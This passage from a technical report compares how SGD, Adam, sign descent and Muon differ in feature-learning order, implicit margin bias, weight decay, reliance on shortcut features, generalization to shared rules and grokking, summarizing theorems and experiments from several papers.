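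Noise therefore seems unlikely to restore a strong-first order for most features of a large language model. The smallest batch in the Llama experiment contained about 131,000 tokens. A pattern that occurs once in 10,000 tokens appears about 13 times in such a batch, which is far above the threshold if the result for two associations carries over. Only much rarer patterns would be learned later. That may be one reason the effective rank of the Llama model barely changed.

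*Phases of Muon* (Paquette, Marshall and colleagues, 2026) reports a compatible result for linear regression with a large weight matrix. When batches are large, the average step along a data direction with variance $\mu$ is proportional to $\sqrt\mu$ with Muon and to $\mu$ with gradient descent. In this model, Muon therefore still learns high-variance directions faster, but by a smaller margin. If one direction has a hundredth of the variance of another, it is learned 10 times more slowly with Muon and 100 times more slowly with gradient descent. The square root appears because the noise is also larger along high-variance directions, and orthogonalization divides the step by the noise's typical size.

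When batches are small, this holds only for the strongest directions, and the weaker ones learn as slowly as under SGD. For data whose variances fall off steeply, the number of directions that benefit is roughly the effective batch size, $B(1+\beta)/(1-\beta)$, where $B$ is the nominal batch size and $\beta$ is the momentum coefficient. Momentum increases the effective batch size because it averages over past batches. At $\beta=0.95$, the increase is 39-fold, so training with strong momentum is closer to the full-batch case than the nominal batch size suggests.

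### Where Adam fits in

Adam has no comparable exact solution, so theorists study sign descent instead. The order in which sign descent learns features depends on the coordinates, even in a single layer with whitened data. With the same strengths, 4 and 1, and weights that start at zero, sign descent moves each entry of the weight matrix at speed 1 until the entry reaches its target.

If the features coincide with the coordinates, the target is $\operatorname{diag}(4,1)$. Both features grow together, and the weak one is complete at time 1 and the strong one at time 4, just as with spectral descent. Now let the features be the sum and the difference of the two coordinates. The target becomes

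$$\begin{pmatrix}2.5&1.5\\1.5&2.5\end{pmatrix}.$$

All four entries rise together until time 1.5, when the off-diagonal entries reach their final values. Because the entries are equal up to then, the network has learned 75% of the strong feature and none of the weak one. The weak feature grows only afterwards, and both are complete at time 2.5. Rotating the coordinates has given the strong feature a long head start.

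Paquette and colleagues found the same dependence in their larger model. If the data directions line up with the coordinates, sign descent takes the same average step as large-batch Muon without momentum, once the learning rate is adjusted. If the directions are random, sign descent learns weak directions as slowly as SGD does. Chen and colleagues add that in rotated coordinates, when a batch contains only a common association, sign descent can weaken what the network has already learned about a rare one. Muon without momentum leaves the rare association unchanged on such a batch.

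Adam therefore falls somewhere between SGD and Muon in the ordering, at a point that depends on how a network's features lie relative to its neurons. Vasudeva and colleagues compared the simplified rules on a linear classifier with 20 classes of unequal size. Spectral descent, when stopped early, was more accurate on the worst class than sign descent was at any stopping point. However, sign descent leaves out Adam's running averages, and none of these theorems covers their effect.

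## Theory: which solution training ends at

Different optimizers often end at different weights when they train an overparameterized model for classification, so the order in which a network learns its features can matter. For simple models, theorists can prove which solution each optimizer approaches.

### Why training continues after the last error

A linear classifier computes a score $w^\top x$ and predicts the label $y=+1$ or $y=-1$ from its sign. The margin of a training example is $y\,w^\top x$, which is positive if the prediction is right. The usual logistic loss, $\log(1+e^{-\text{margin}})$, shrinks as the margin grows but never reaches zero. It is 0.0067 at a margin of 5 and 0.000045 at a margin of 10. Training therefore continues even after the classifier gets every training example right, because scaling up the weights still lowers the loss.

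Predictions depend only on the direction of $w$, so doubling all the weights doubles every margin but changes no prediction. If the data are separable, meaning that some direction classifies every training example correctly, then usually a range of directions does. As the weights grow, their direction keeps changing within this range and approaches a limit, which is the solution the optimizer selects.

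To compare directions, theorists divide the smallest margin by the size of the weights:

$$\gamma(w)=\frac{\min_i\, y_i\,w^\top x_i}{\lVert w\rVert}.$$

With the $\ell_2$ norm (the root of the summed squares), the margin is the ordinary distance from the boundary to the nearest training example. With the $\ell_\infty$ norm (the largest absolute weight), it is the distance measured by summing the absolute changes in the input coordinates. The direction with the largest margin can differ between norms.

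### Each optimizer maximizes a different margin

Soudry and colleagues proved in 2018 that gradient descent on separable data converges in direction to the classifier with the largest $\ell_2$ margin. Zhang, Zou and Cao showed in *The Implicit Bias of Adam on Separable Data* (2024) that full-batch Adam reaches the largest $\ell_\infty$ margin instead, if its stability constant $\epsilon$ is zero.

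*Implicit bias of Normalized Steepest Descent in Multiclass Classification* (Fan, Schmidt and Thrampoulidis, 2025) extended the theory to problems with several classes, where the weights form a matrix with one row per class. An example's margin is the score of the correct class minus the highest score among the other classes. The paper proved that sign descent and Adam maximize the margin relative to the size of the largest entry of this matrix, while spectral descent maximizes it relative to the largest singular value. A later version, *Implicit Bias of Spectral Descent and Muon on Multiclass Separable Data*, adds momentum and so covers Muon.

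The proof compares how fast the weights and the margin grow. Under sign descent, no weight can move by more than $\eta$ per step, so after steps of total length $S$ the largest weight is at most about $S$. Let $\gamma$ be the largest $\ell_\infty$ margin that any classifier can have. Once the loss is small, each step lowers the logarithm of the loss by about $\gamma\eta$ or more. The smallest margin is roughly the negative of this logarithm, so it grows to at least about $\gamma S$. Dividing the smallest margin by the largest weight gives at least about $\gamma$, which is the maximum by definition. The same argument works for any rule whose steps have a fixed size in some norm, which is why spectral descent maximizes the spectral margin.

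With a single example that has label +1 and two features of strength 10 and 1, gradient descent from zero only adds multiples of (10, 1), so it weights the features 10 to 1. The strong feature then contributes 100 times as much to the score as the weak one, which supplies about 1% of the total. Sign descent weights both features equally, so the strong feature contributes only 10 times as much and the weak one supplies about 9%.

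Suppose that the strong feature is misleading in a new example, with value $s$, while the weak feature is still 1. The classifier trained by gradient descent is correct when $10s+1>0$, or $s>-0.1$. The one trained by sign descent is correct when $s>-1$, so it tolerates a misleading value ten times as large. If the strong feature reverses completely, to $s=-10$, both classifiers fail.

Muon makes a difference only when the weights form a real matrix. For a single weight vector, the spectral norm equals the $\ell_2$ norm, so Muon heads in the same direction as gradient descent. To compare all three rules, let the data point itself be a matrix $X$ with singular values 10 and 1, and let the score be the sum of the products of the entries of $X$ and $W$. In one case $X$ is $\operatorname{diag}(10,1)$, and in the other it is the rotated matrix with entries 5.5 and 4.5 that served as the example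 gradient earlier. The weak direction then supplies these shares of the score:

| Rule | Features along the coordinates | Rotated features |
|---|---|---|
| Gradient descent | 1% | 1% |
| Sign descent | 9% | 0% |
| Spectral descent | 9% | 9% |

In the rotated case, sign descent makes all four weights equal, so its solution has no component along the weak direction, just like its first step earlier. Adam's $\ell_\infty$ bias therefore helps weak features when they line up with the coordinate axes, but not in general.

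### Slow limits, small constants and small batches

All these theorems describe the limit of infinite training. For plain gradient descent, the gap to the largest possible margin shrinks only as $1/\log t$, where $t$ is the number of steps. Halving the gap therefore means squaring the number of steps, for example from a thousand to a million. Zhang and colleagues proved that with a suitable learning-rate schedule, Adam's gap shrinks as $t^{-1/3}$ up to a logarithmic factor, so halving it takes only about eight times as many steps. Most of this advantage comes from steps that don't shrink with the gradient. Gradient descent that divides each gradient by its length also approaches the largest $\ell_2$ margin at a polynomial rate.

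The constant $\epsilon$ in Adam's denominator changes which solution training converges to. As the loss approaches zero, so do the gradients, and $\epsilon$ eventually dominates the denominator. Adam then divides every weight's step by the same number and behaves like gradient descent with momentum. In the limit, Adam with its usual $\epsilon$ of $10^{-8}$ therefore converges to the solution with the largest $\ell_2$ margin.

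Fan and Szepesvári (2026), in *On the Two Faces of Adam in Separable Linear Classification*, calculated how long Adam takes to move from the $\ell_\infty$ solution to the $\ell_2$ solution. If the learning rate falls like $1/\sqrt t$, Adam's steps turn into gradient steps after a number of iterations proportional to $\log^2(1/\epsilon)$, but its classifier comes close to the $\ell_2$ solution only after a number that grows like a power of $1/\epsilon$. The weight vector is already long when the steps change, and the later steps are so small that turning it takes a huge number of them. In experiments on eight synthetic datasets with $\epsilon=10^{-11}$, more than 83% of the gap between the two solutions remained after the steps had become almost pure gradient steps. For any realistic length of training, the $\ell_\infty$ margin therefore describes full-batch Adam on such data better than the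 $\ell_2$ margin does.

Muon has a similar constant, about $10^{-7}$, in the division that precedes its polynomial. Wu, Mansouri and Zhu (2026), in *From Spectral to Frobenius*, proved that Muon as implemented, with this constant and a fixed number of polynomial rounds, also ends at the $\ell_2$ margin of gradient descent. When the gradient is far smaller than the constant, the division only rescales it. The five rounds then multiply all its tiny singular values by the same factor, about 485, so the step is a multiple of the gradient. This requires the size of the gradient to fall well below $10^{-9}$, which never happens in a language model because its loss on text stays far above zero.

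Even without the constant, five rounds don't reproduce exact orthogonalization. For a data point $\operatorname{diag}(2,1)$, gradient descent weights the two directions 2 to 1, while ideal Muon weights them equally. Wu and colleagues showed that the standard polynomial gives the strong direction between 5/9 and 3/4 of the weak direction's weight. In this case, practical Muon gives the weak direction more weight than the theory of spectral descent predicts.

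Small batches complicate the theory more seriously, because engineers usually train with them. SGD keeps its $\ell_2$ preference at any batch size, but *Implicit Bias of Per-sample Adam on Separable Data* (Baek, Song and Yun, 2025) proved that Adam can lose its $\ell_\infty$ preference completely when it trains on one example at a time, with data such as (1, 1, 1, 1) and (2, 2, 2, −2). All coordinates of each example have the same absolute value, so its squared gradient is the same for every weight. Adam's average of squared gradients is then also the same for every weight, so the rescaling doesn't affect the direction, and training ends at the largest $\ell_2$ margin. Full-batch Adam squares the combined gradient, whose coordinates differ, and reaches the largest $\ell_\infty$ margin on the same data. On random Gaussian data, Adam with a batch of one reached neither solution, but it ended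 closer to the $\ell_2$ solution than full-batch Adam did.

Sign descent with strong momentum approximately maximizes the $\ell_\infty$ margin at any batch size, so it is a poor stand-in for Adam in this respect. In *The Implicit Bias of Steepest Descent with Mini-batch Stochastic Gradient*, Li, Tang and Zou (2026) studied sign descent and Muon. For the versions without momentum, they could guarantee success on every separable dataset only with full batches, and they constructed a dataset on which smaller batches fail. With momentum, both methods approach the largest margin in their own norm to within a gap that vanishes as the batch grows or as the momentum coefficient approaches 1.

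### How weight decay limits the weights

Weight decay stops the endless growth that the margin theorems depend on. Consider sign descent with decay:

$$W\leftarrow(1-\eta\lambda)W-\eta\operatorname{sign}(G).$$

If a weight has absolute value $1/\lambda$, decay shrinks it by $\eta$ per step, which is exactly as much as the second term can add. No weight can stay above $1/\lambda$. Xie and Li proved a version of this for AdamW in 2024: if AdamW converges, it converges to a stationary point of the loss under a limit on the largest absolute weight. (A single Adam step can exceed $\eta$, up to tenfold with the default settings, but its long-run average can't.)

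The same balance applies to Muon's singular values. Decay removes $\eta\lambda\sigma$ from a singular value $\sigma$, and the orthogonal step adds at most $\eta$, so no singular value can stay above $1/\lambda$. At $\lambda=0.1$, AdamW limits every weight to 10 and Muon limits every singular value to 10. Muon's limit is far stricter for large matrices, because a 1,000 by 1,000 matrix with every weight equal to 10 has a singular value of 10,000. PyTorch's option to match the size of Muon's steps to AdamW's raises Muon's limit to about 63 for a matrix of this size. SGD has no fixed limit, because its decay balances the gradient itself, $\lambda W=-G$.

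On separable data, the loss pushes the weights outward until they reach the limit. In the example with strengths 10 and 1, sign descent with decay takes both weights to $1/\lambda$, so it treats the features equally, as it does without decay. Decay also sets the time scale of this process to about $1/(\eta\lambda)$ steps, or 10,000 steps for $\eta=0.001$ and $\lambda=0.1$. An optimizer's norm can therefore shape the weights within an ordinary training run.

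Noise weakens the effect. With noisy gradients, a weight settles on average where decay balances the average sign of the gradient. In the earlier example, the true gradient was 0.1 and the average sign was 0.08, so at $\lambda=0.1$ the weight would settle near 0.8, far below the limit of 10. Since the average sign is nearly proportional to a weak gradient, such a weight behaves much as it would under SGD with decay.

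### Networks with several layers

*The Implicit Bias of Adam and Muon on Smooth Homogeneous Neural Networks* (Gronich and Vardi, 2026) extends the margin results beyond linear classifiers. A network is homogeneous if multiplying all its weights by a number $\alpha$ multiplies its output by a fixed power of $\alpha$. Networks without bias terms typically have this property. Scaling up the weights of a homogeneous network leaves its predictions unchanged, as in the linear case. "Smooth" means that the slope of the output never jumps as the weights change. This rules out the activation function ReLU, $\max(0,z)$, but allows its square.

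Suppose that the learning rate decays fast enough and that the direction of the weights converges to one with a positive margin. Gronich and Vardi proved that the limit is then a stationary point of the problem

$$\min_\theta\ \tfrac12\lVert\theta\rVert^2\quad\text{subject to}\quad y_i f(x_i;\theta)\ge 1\ \text{ for all } i,$$

where $\theta$ stands for all the weights and $f$ for the network's output. Solving this problem is equivalent to maximizing the margin. The norm is $\ell_2$ for gradient descent with momentum and $\ell_\infty$ for Adam without $\epsilon$. For Muon with exact orthogonalization, it is the largest singular value found in any layer.

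For the usual mixture of Muon for the matrices $W_k$ and Adam for the remaining weights $u$, the norm is

$$\max\Big\{\frac{\eta_A}{\eta_M}\,\max_k\lVert W_k\rVert_{\mathrm{sp}},\ \lVert u\rVert_\infty\Big\},$$

where $\eta_A$ and $\eta_M$ are the base learning rates of Adam and Muon, and $\mathrm{sp}$ marks the spectral norm. Doubling Muon's learning rate lets the matrices grow twice as large relative to the other weights at no cost in the norm. Engineers choose this ratio to make training fast and stable, but it also affects which solution the network approaches.

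To test the theory, Gronich and Vardi trained two-layer networks on 2,048 images to tell odd from even handwritten digits, stopping when the loss reached $10^{-8}$. Normalized gradient descent achieved the largest $\ell_2$ margin, Adam and sign descent with momentum the largest $\ell_\infty$ margins, and Muon the largest spectral margin. The pattern also held for ordinary ReLU networks, which the theorem doesn't cover.

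The theorem is weaker than its linear counterpart because a stationary point satisfies the first-order conditions for a maximum but need not have the largest margin. A nonlinear network can have many such points, and the starting weights can affect which one a run reaches. Even a complete list of them would not directly show which features the network uses. Vasudeva, Lee and colleagues (2025) made this criticism of earlier results of the same type in *The Rich and the Simple*, and analyzed a smaller problem in which they could track the features themselves.

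### A straight boundary and a bent one

Their data form three round clusters in a plane. The positive class has two clusters, to the upper right and lower right of the origin, and the negative class has one on the left. In their simulations, the centers are at (0.225, 0.3), (0.225, −0.3) and (−0.375, 0), and the noise has a standard deviation of 0.1 in each direction. The horizontal coordinate $x_1$ nearly separates the classes on its own, so it is the simple feature. The vertical coordinate $x_2$ helps only through its distance from zero, and using it requires a bent boundary. The best boundary is close to $x_1=-|x_2|/2$.

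The network has one hidden layer of ReLU neurons. Each neuron computes $\max(0,w^\top x)$, and training changes only the input weights $w$. The output weights are fixed at +1 for half of the neurons and −1 for the other half.

Under gradient flow, every neuron turns toward the horizontal axis. A positive neuron that points up and to the right responds mostly to the upper cluster at first. As it turns toward the horizontal, it responds more and more to the lower cluster too, and the vertical pulls of the two clusters cancel. In the end, all positive neurons point along (1, 0) and all negative ones along (−1, 0). Up to a scale factor, the network computes

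$$\tfrac12\max(0,x_1)-\tfrac12\max(0,-x_1)=\tfrac12x_1,$$

and its boundary is the vertical line $x_1=0$.

Sign descent takes steps of equal size in both coordinates, however small the vertical part of the gradient is. A positive neuron that starts above the horizontal axis therefore moves along (1, 1) at every step, and one that starts below moves along (1, −1). For negative neurons the vertical steps alternate between up and down, so they end up pointing along (−1, 0). With a quarter of the neurons in each diagonal direction, the network computes

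$$\tfrac14\max(0,x_1+x_2)+\tfrac14\max(0,x_1-x_2)-\tfrac12\max(0,-x_1).$$

Between $x_1=-|x_2|$ and $x_1=0$ this equals $\tfrac14(3x_1+|x_2|)$, so the boundary is $x_1=-|x_2|/3$. It bends in the same direction as the best possible boundary, but less sharply.

Vasudeva, Lee and colleagues proved that the bent boundary has a lower test error than the straight one if the clusters are far enough apart relative to the noise. For the cluster positions above, the error is about 0.07% for the bent boundary and 0.6% for the straight one. The error comparison allows the noise to be somewhat smaller horizontally than vertically, but the two theorems about training require equal noise in both directions. The theorem for sign descent also requires small initial weights and clusters that are neither too close together nor too far apart.

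Perhaps the biggest simplification is the linear loss, which is the negative margin. Under this loss, how much an example counts in the gradient doesn't depend on how well the network already classifies it. Logistic loss behaves similarly early in training, when all scores are near zero. Later it concentrates on the examples with the smallest margins, which could in principle bend gradient descent's decision boundary too. The theorems may therefore describe the early phase of ordinary training better than its end, even though they let training time go to infinity.

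The theorems also assume unlimited data and leave out Adam's moving averages. Vasudeva, Lee and colleagues relaxed several of these assumptions in an experiment with 5,000 examples, logistic loss and full Adam, but kept the output weights fixed. The decision boundaries kept their shapes, but Adam's advantage in test accuracy was only 0.32 percentage points. It was about 0.6 points when the clusters were closer together, and 0.2 points when 18 noise dimensions were also added. These runs set both of Adam's averaging coefficients to 0.9999, which averages the gradient over many more steps than the usual 0.9.

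They also prove a theorem for Adam with such long averages, but only for clusters that have shrunk to single points. In that case, Adam's boundary is still more bent than gradient descent's, but the difference is smaller. Even gradient descent no longer learns a perfectly straight line, because some neurons respond to only one of the two positive points and nothing cancels their vertical pull.

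## Experiments with planted features: shortcuts and shared rules

Vasudeva, Lee and colleagues also tested whether SGD and Adam differ on real images and text as they do on three clusters in a plane. They used datasets with a shortcut, a simple spurious feature that agrees with the label in most or all training examples. The core feature is the one that determines the label. A network that relies on the shortcut fails on test examples where the two features disagree.

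### Shortcuts that mislead SGD more than Adam

Their simplest test used handwritten digits from the MNIST dataset. A two-layer network had to tell zeros from ones and twos, and every image had a 2-by-2-pixel patch in the top left corner, red for zeros and green for the rest. They trained the network with each optimizer to the same low loss and then swapped the colors in the test images. The network trained with SGD still classified 66.6% correctly, and the one trained with Adam 86%. The SGD-trained network also agreed with a linear classifier on 95.5% of the test images, compared with 84% for the Adam-trained one. This fits the theory, in which gradient descent learns a straight boundary and sign descent learns a bent one.

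For the larger datasets, they sorted the test examples into groups by label and shortcut and reported the accuracy in the group where the network did worst. This worst-group accuracy is low if the network follows the shortcut. The table gives it in percent, with the variation between runs:

| Dataset | What the network predicts | Shortcut | SGD | Adam |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Waterbirds | Land bird or water bird | Background | 72.0 ± 0.9 | 73.4 ± 2.6 |
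| CelebA | Blond hair or not | Gender | 67.6 ± 3.1 | 68.2 ± 2.7 |
| MultiNLI | How one sentence relates to another | Negation words | 54.4 ± 1.6 | 67.2 ± 1.9 |
| CivilComments | Toxic comment or not | Mention of gender, race or religion | 43.7 ± 4.2 | 69.6 ± 2.2 |
| Dominoes | Car or truck | A digit above the vehicle | 0.8 ± 0.4 | 14.2 ± 3.2 |

On Waterbirds and CelebA, the differences are smaller than the variation between runs, so these two datasets show no clear advantage for Adam. The gaps on the two text datasets are large, but tuning may explain part of them. For text, Vasudeva, Lee and colleagues tried two learning rates with Adam and only one with SGD. *Fantastic Optimizers and Where to Find Them* warns that the best settings for one optimizer may be far from the best for another, so each needs to be tuned separately. On CivilComments, SGD was also 11 points worse in average accuracy,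 so it may have trained poorly overall. That explanation is less convincing for MultiNLI, where SGD was less than 2 points worse on average but 13 points worse in the worst group.

The experiments on the first four datasets also provide little evidence about which features a network learns from scratch, because they started from networks that other researchers had already trained on large collections of images or text. The optimizer mainly affected which existing features these networks came to use.

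The Dominoes networks did start from random weights. Each image shows a handwritten 0 or 1 above a photograph of a car or truck, and the digit matches the vehicle in 95% of the training images. Guessing would give 50% accuracy, so worst-group accuracies of 0.8% and 14.2% show that both networks were following the digit in those groups. To find out whether the networks had learned anything about vehicles, Vasudeva, Lee and colleagues retrained only the last layer, using data in which the digit didn't predict the vehicle. Worst-group accuracy rose to 71.0% for SGD and 84.7% for Adam. Both networks had therefore learned features of the vehicles that they barely used, and Adam's were better. When the digit matched in 99% of the training images, Adam's worst-group accuracy was 0.2%, but retraining the last layer still raised it to 71.4%, compared with 60.4% for SGD.

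Vasudeva, Deora and colleagues ran a similar comparison on the same kind of images, adding Muon and Shampoo. After they retrained the last layer, networks trained with Adam, Shampoo or Muon had much higher worst-group accuracy than those trained with SGD. Muon and Shampoo also consistently beat SGD without retraining, and networks trained with Muon learned the vehicle features faster.

The last test in *The Rich and the Simple* used artificial data in which every input is a list of 50 values, each +1 or −1. The label depends on eight of them and is positive if

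$$x_1+x_1x_2+\dots+x_1x_2\cdots x_8\ge 0 .$$

Another single value serves as the shortcut and agrees with the label 90% of the time. Vasudeva, Lee and colleagues tuned the learning rate for each optimizer and compared the networks at a similar training loss. They then retrained the last layer to predict either the core function or the shortcut, and measured how well its output correlated with each. For the core function, the correlation was 0.51 with SGD and 0.87 with Adam. For the shortcut, it was 0.78 with SGD and 0.36 with Adam. Test accuracy was 89.6% with SGD and 97.9% with Adam.

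The size of this gap depended on the initial weights. With PyTorch's default initialization, the correlations for the core function were 0.75 and 0.84, and the accuracies differed by less than 2 points. Both networks learned the shortcut early, but Adam's then quickly lost most of it while learning the core function, whereas SGD's kept it. Adam's advantage in this case therefore arose after the shortcut was learned, which is not the order the simple theory would suggest.

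### A faint shortcut that misleads Muon more than SGD

Dragutinović and colleagues found the opposite ranking in a similar experiment. They again used MNIST, but with all ten digits, and added one bright pixel to each training image. The pixel's location was different for each digit, so both the shape of the digit and the location of the pixel were enough to determine the label. They trained a small convolutional network, a common type of image classifier, with batches of 64 images and tested it in four ways:

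- on images like the training images, with the matching pixel
- on ordinary digits without the pixel
- on digits with the pixel of a different digit, where the shape counts as the right answer
- on the same conflicting images, where the pixel counts as the right answer

With SGD, the network was about equally accurate with and without the pixel until its accuracy on ordinary digits peaked. With Muon, the two accuracies diverged earlier, so the network already relied noticeably on the pixel when its accuracy on ordinary digits peaked. By the end of training, the SGD-trained network followed the shape more often than the pixel on images where the two conflicted, while the Muon-trained network followed the pixel more often. Training for 100 epochs (passes through the training data) instead of 10 did not change this result for SGD.

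To compare this with the theory of linear networks, Dragutinović and colleagues assumed that each feature has a strength $s_i$ that grows like a singular value. They then estimated how much the feature influences the answer, which they call its presence:

$$p_i=s_i\,\min\!\left(\frac{1}{\max_t s_i(t)},\ \frac{1}{s_1+s_2}\right).$$

The first term in the minimum keeps the presence from exceeding 1, and the second makes the two features compete. For example, suppose the shape has a final strength of 4 and the pixel 1. Gradient flow passes through a stage where the shape has strength near 4 and presence 1, while the pixel has strength near 0 and presence 0. Spectral descent passes through a stage where both have strength 1, which gives the shape presence 0.25 and the pixel presence 0.5. The weaker feature can thus have the higher presence for a while just because it is closer to its final strength.

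The measured accuracies on conflicting images followed curves of a similar shape for both optimizers. However, the linear theory doesn't explain why the networks still differed at the end. In a linear network, both rules finish with the same strengths, so the presences would be 0.8 and 0.2 in either case.

The networks represented both features, whichever optimizer had trained them. A linear classifier trained on the last hidden layer could identify either the digit or the pixel perfectly on the conflicting images. As with Dominoes, a network can represent a feature without using it for its answer, and here the optimizer changed which feature the network used.

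Dragutinović and colleagues then varied the brightness of the pixel and recorded the best accuracy each optimizer reached on ordinary digits during training. SGD did best when the pixel was faint, and Muon did best when it was bright. When only 95% or 90% of the training images contained the pixel, they measured accuracy on conflicting images instead and found the same reversal. Adam could also do worse than SGD.

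These comparisons use tuned learning rates, but they select the checkpoint (a saved state of the network during training) that performs best on images without the shortcut. An engineer who doesn't know about the shortcut has no such images, so they can't use them to decide when to stop training. The results therefore show that SGD reaches a better network at some point during training when the pixel is faint, but they don't establish that it ends with one.

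### What decides which optimizer does better

The experiments give different results about which optimizer resists shortcuts, but they are compatible if a bias toward the strongest feature helps when that feature is the core one and hurts when it is the shortcut. In Dominoes, the shortcut (a digit) is much easier to recognize than the core feature (a vehicle). In the pixel experiment, the core feature (the digit's shape) is stronger until the shortcut pixel becomes bright.

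The earlier linear classifier with a single training example shows the same reversal. If the core feature has strength 1 and the shortcut has strength $a$, each on its own coordinate, the shortcut supplies $a^2/(1+a^2)$ of the score under gradient descent and $a/(1+a)$ under sign descent. When the shortcut is half as strong as the core feature, these shares are 20% and 33%. When the two are equally strong, both shares are 50%, and when the shortcut is twice as strong, they are 80% and 67%.

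This explanation could easily become circular, since "strong" might just mean "whatever SGD learns first". The brightness experiment is the best evidence for the explanation because Dragutinović and colleagues directly changed the shortcut's strength and kept everything else the same. For photographs or text, nobody has an independent measure of strength, so it's hard to predict which optimizer will do better.

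The strength of a feature also depends on the optimizer. *Spreading a Shortcut Can Reverse AdamW's Advantage over L2* (2026) compares two versions of one shortcut, one concentrated in four input coordinates and the other spread faintly over 196. Both have the same $\ell_2$ norm, so one is a rotation of the other. With SGD and a penalty on squared weights, all 3,920 test predictions were the same for both versions. AdamW reached the same training loss, but when the shortcut pointed to the wrong label at test time, AdamW did much better than SGD with the concentrated version and much worse with the spread-out one.

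The way sign descent sets weights may explain this. If the four coordinates each have size 1, the 196 must each have size 1/7 to keep the norm the same, since $196/7^2=4$. Sign descent gives all these coordinates weights of equal size, so the shortcut's contribution to the score is proportional to the sum of their absolute values. That sum is $196/7=28$ for the spread-out tint and 4 for the concentrated version. The tint is therefore seven times as strong for sign descent, although it is no stronger for SGD.

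The colored patch in *The Rich and the Simple* covered only four pixels, which favors Adam. Muon's step doesn't depend on rotations, so in theory spreading a shortcut over more pixels should not affect Muon the way it affects Adam.

### A rule shared between domains

Simplicity bias can also help when a network has to find one rule behind many different-looking examples. Dragutinović and colleagues tested this with a routing task, a toy version of handling several kinds of input, such as text, images and sound, in one model. The task has seven input domains and seven output domains. Each input domain represents the numbers 1 to 4 with its own four perpendicular vectors, and the network must map each number to the same fixed output vector in every domain. Each domain has its own linear encoder or decoder, but all domains share one hidden layer of 64 by 64 weights.

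During training, each input domain is paired only with the output domain of the same number and the next one, so the network trains on 14 of the 49 possible pairs. It can memorize each pair separately, or it can translate all inputs into a common representation, which would also give the right answer for the other 35 pairs.

This is the experiment from the start of the report, in which only SGD generalized to the unseen pairs. The hidden layer trained by SGD had a rank of about 4, as many directions as the task needs. Spectral descent produced a much higher effective rank and memorized the pairs. (Other researchers treat high rank as a sign of rich features, but here it came with worse generalization.)

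Dragutinović and colleagues explain the result with an earlier analysis of gradient descent by Saxe, Sodhani and Lewallen (2022). A hidden direction that serves many pairs receives a gradient from each of them, so its total gradient is larger than that of a direction that serves only one pair. Since growth under gradient descent is exponential at first, the shared direction quickly outgrows the rest, and little error is left for the pair-specific directions to correct. Spectral descent removes the difference in gradient size, so the shared direction no longer grows faster, and which solution the network learns depends on other things, such as the random initial weights.

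Spectral descent failed here even with small batches of 14 examples, although small-batch noise had made Muon learn features in order of strength in Jacobs and Burkholz's experiments. The way the batches were built may explain the difference. Each batch contained one example from every trained pair, so the noise came only from which of the four numbers was drawn. Theory predicts that Muon behaves like SGD when the noise is equal in all directions, and this noise was far from equal.

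### A rule shared between number sequences

In the same paper, Dragutinović and colleagues trained a two-layer transformer to predict the next number in a sequence. The numbers 1 to 8 are arranged in a circle, and each sequence moves around the circle in steps of a fixed size, called the skip. A skip of 3 starting from 1 gives 1, 4, 7, 2, 5, 8, 3, 6 and so on. They trained the model on skips of 1, 2, 3, −1 and −3 and tested it on −2. The training data include two skips together with their reverses, so a model that learns how forward and backward steps are related could work out the reverse of 2.

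The SGD-trained transformer predicted the held-out skip nearly as well as the skip of 2, which was in the training data. The Muon-trained transformer learned all five training skips but did poorly on the held-out one. SGD's solution had low rank and depended more on one of the two attention heads in each layer, while Muon's used both heads about equally. This matches the theory for linear attention. The result was the same when the held-out skip was −1 instead, and with three or four heads per layer.

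Adam and AdamW also failed to learn the unseen skip, so the failure is not specific to Muon. Adding weight decay to Muon did not help, nor did introducing the skips gradually in four different schedules, so neither too little regularization nor a poor order of training examples seems to be the cause.

Another experiment supports the explanation based on heads. Dragutinović and colleagues trained with AdamW but let it update only one head at first and then the next, and within each head they unfroze the key and query weights row by row. The transformer learned the unseen skip better than with ordinary AdamW, but success varied greatly with the learning rate. They could not try this method with Muon, because orthogonalization treats a weight matrix as a whole.

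SGD's advantage was also fragile. The transformer had no normalization layers and no MLPs (the ordinary neural network layers that usually follow attention), and its loss was the mean squared error. SGD stopped generalizing to the unseen skip when Dragutinović and colleagues made any one of these changes:

- replacing the squared error with cross-entropy, the usual loss for language models
- adding layer normalization, which rescales the activations
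- adding MLPs
- reducing the rank of each head from 12 to 8 or 4

Language models normally have the first three features on this list. SGD also failed to learn the task unless the learning rate was five times as high in the first layer as in the second. The experiment shows that the choice of optimizer can determine whether a transformer learns a shared rule, but it gives little reason to expect that a language model trained with SGD would learn one.

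### Does Muon speed up grokking?

Muon also seems to do better in another group of experiments, on grokking. In grokking, a network first memorizes its training examples and does badly on all others. Its accuracy on the others rises only much later, often suddenly. Researchers usually study this with modular arithmetic, in which numbers wrap around as on a clock. With a modulus of 97, for example, 90 + 10 = 3. The network is trained on the answers for some pairs of numbers and must predict the rest.

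*Muon Optimizer Accelerates Grokking* (2025) reports that grokking occurred at a mean epoch of 102.89 with Muon, compared with 153.09 with AdamW. This doesn't contradict the transformer experiment with skips, because AdamW, the baseline here, failed on the unseen skip just as Muon did. The held-out examples here are also easier, since they are random pairs of numbers that the network has already seen in other pairs, whereas the skip of −2 was missing from the training data.

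The study is weak evidence about the size of the effect. It reports no learning rates and no search for good ones, so AdamW may have been poorly tuned. The paper mentions seven tasks but lists six, and its p-value is too small for the test statistic it reports.

Later work has tested the claim more carefully. Wang (2026), in *The Active Ingredient in Muon's Grokking*, trained a one-layer transformer on addition with modulus 97 and changed one part of Muon at a time. As usual, AdamW trained the embeddings and the output layer in every version. Wang recorded both the step at which accuracy on held-out pairs first reached 95% and the step after which it stayed there. These are averages over five runs at a learning rate of 0.001:

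| Rule for the hidden matrices | First reaches 95% | Stays above 95% |
|---|---|---|
| Muon | 1,856 | 1,856 |
| Muon without its scale factor | 1,744 | 1,744 |
| Scale factor without orthogonalization | 3,088 | 4,932 |
| AdamW | 2,372 | 4,488 |
| Muon with one polynomial round instead of five | 1,544 | 3,136 |

The speedup comes from orthogonalization, since Muon is just as fast without the factor that adjusts its step to the shape of the matrix. In the last row, which uses a single, approximate round of orthogonalization, the network reaches 95% soonest but often drops below it again. The comparison therefore depends heavily on whether we measure when the network first reaches 95% or when it stays there.

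Muon's advantage over AdamW depends on the learning rate and the task. At a learning rate of 0.003, AdamW first reached 95% after 838 steps and Muon after 881, although AdamW took longer to settle. On subtraction, AdamW needed 5,850 steps, while Muon needed 8,925 and failed in one run out of five. Wang attributes this to Muon's scale factor. Without it, Muon needed 6,230 steps, still no faster than AdamW.

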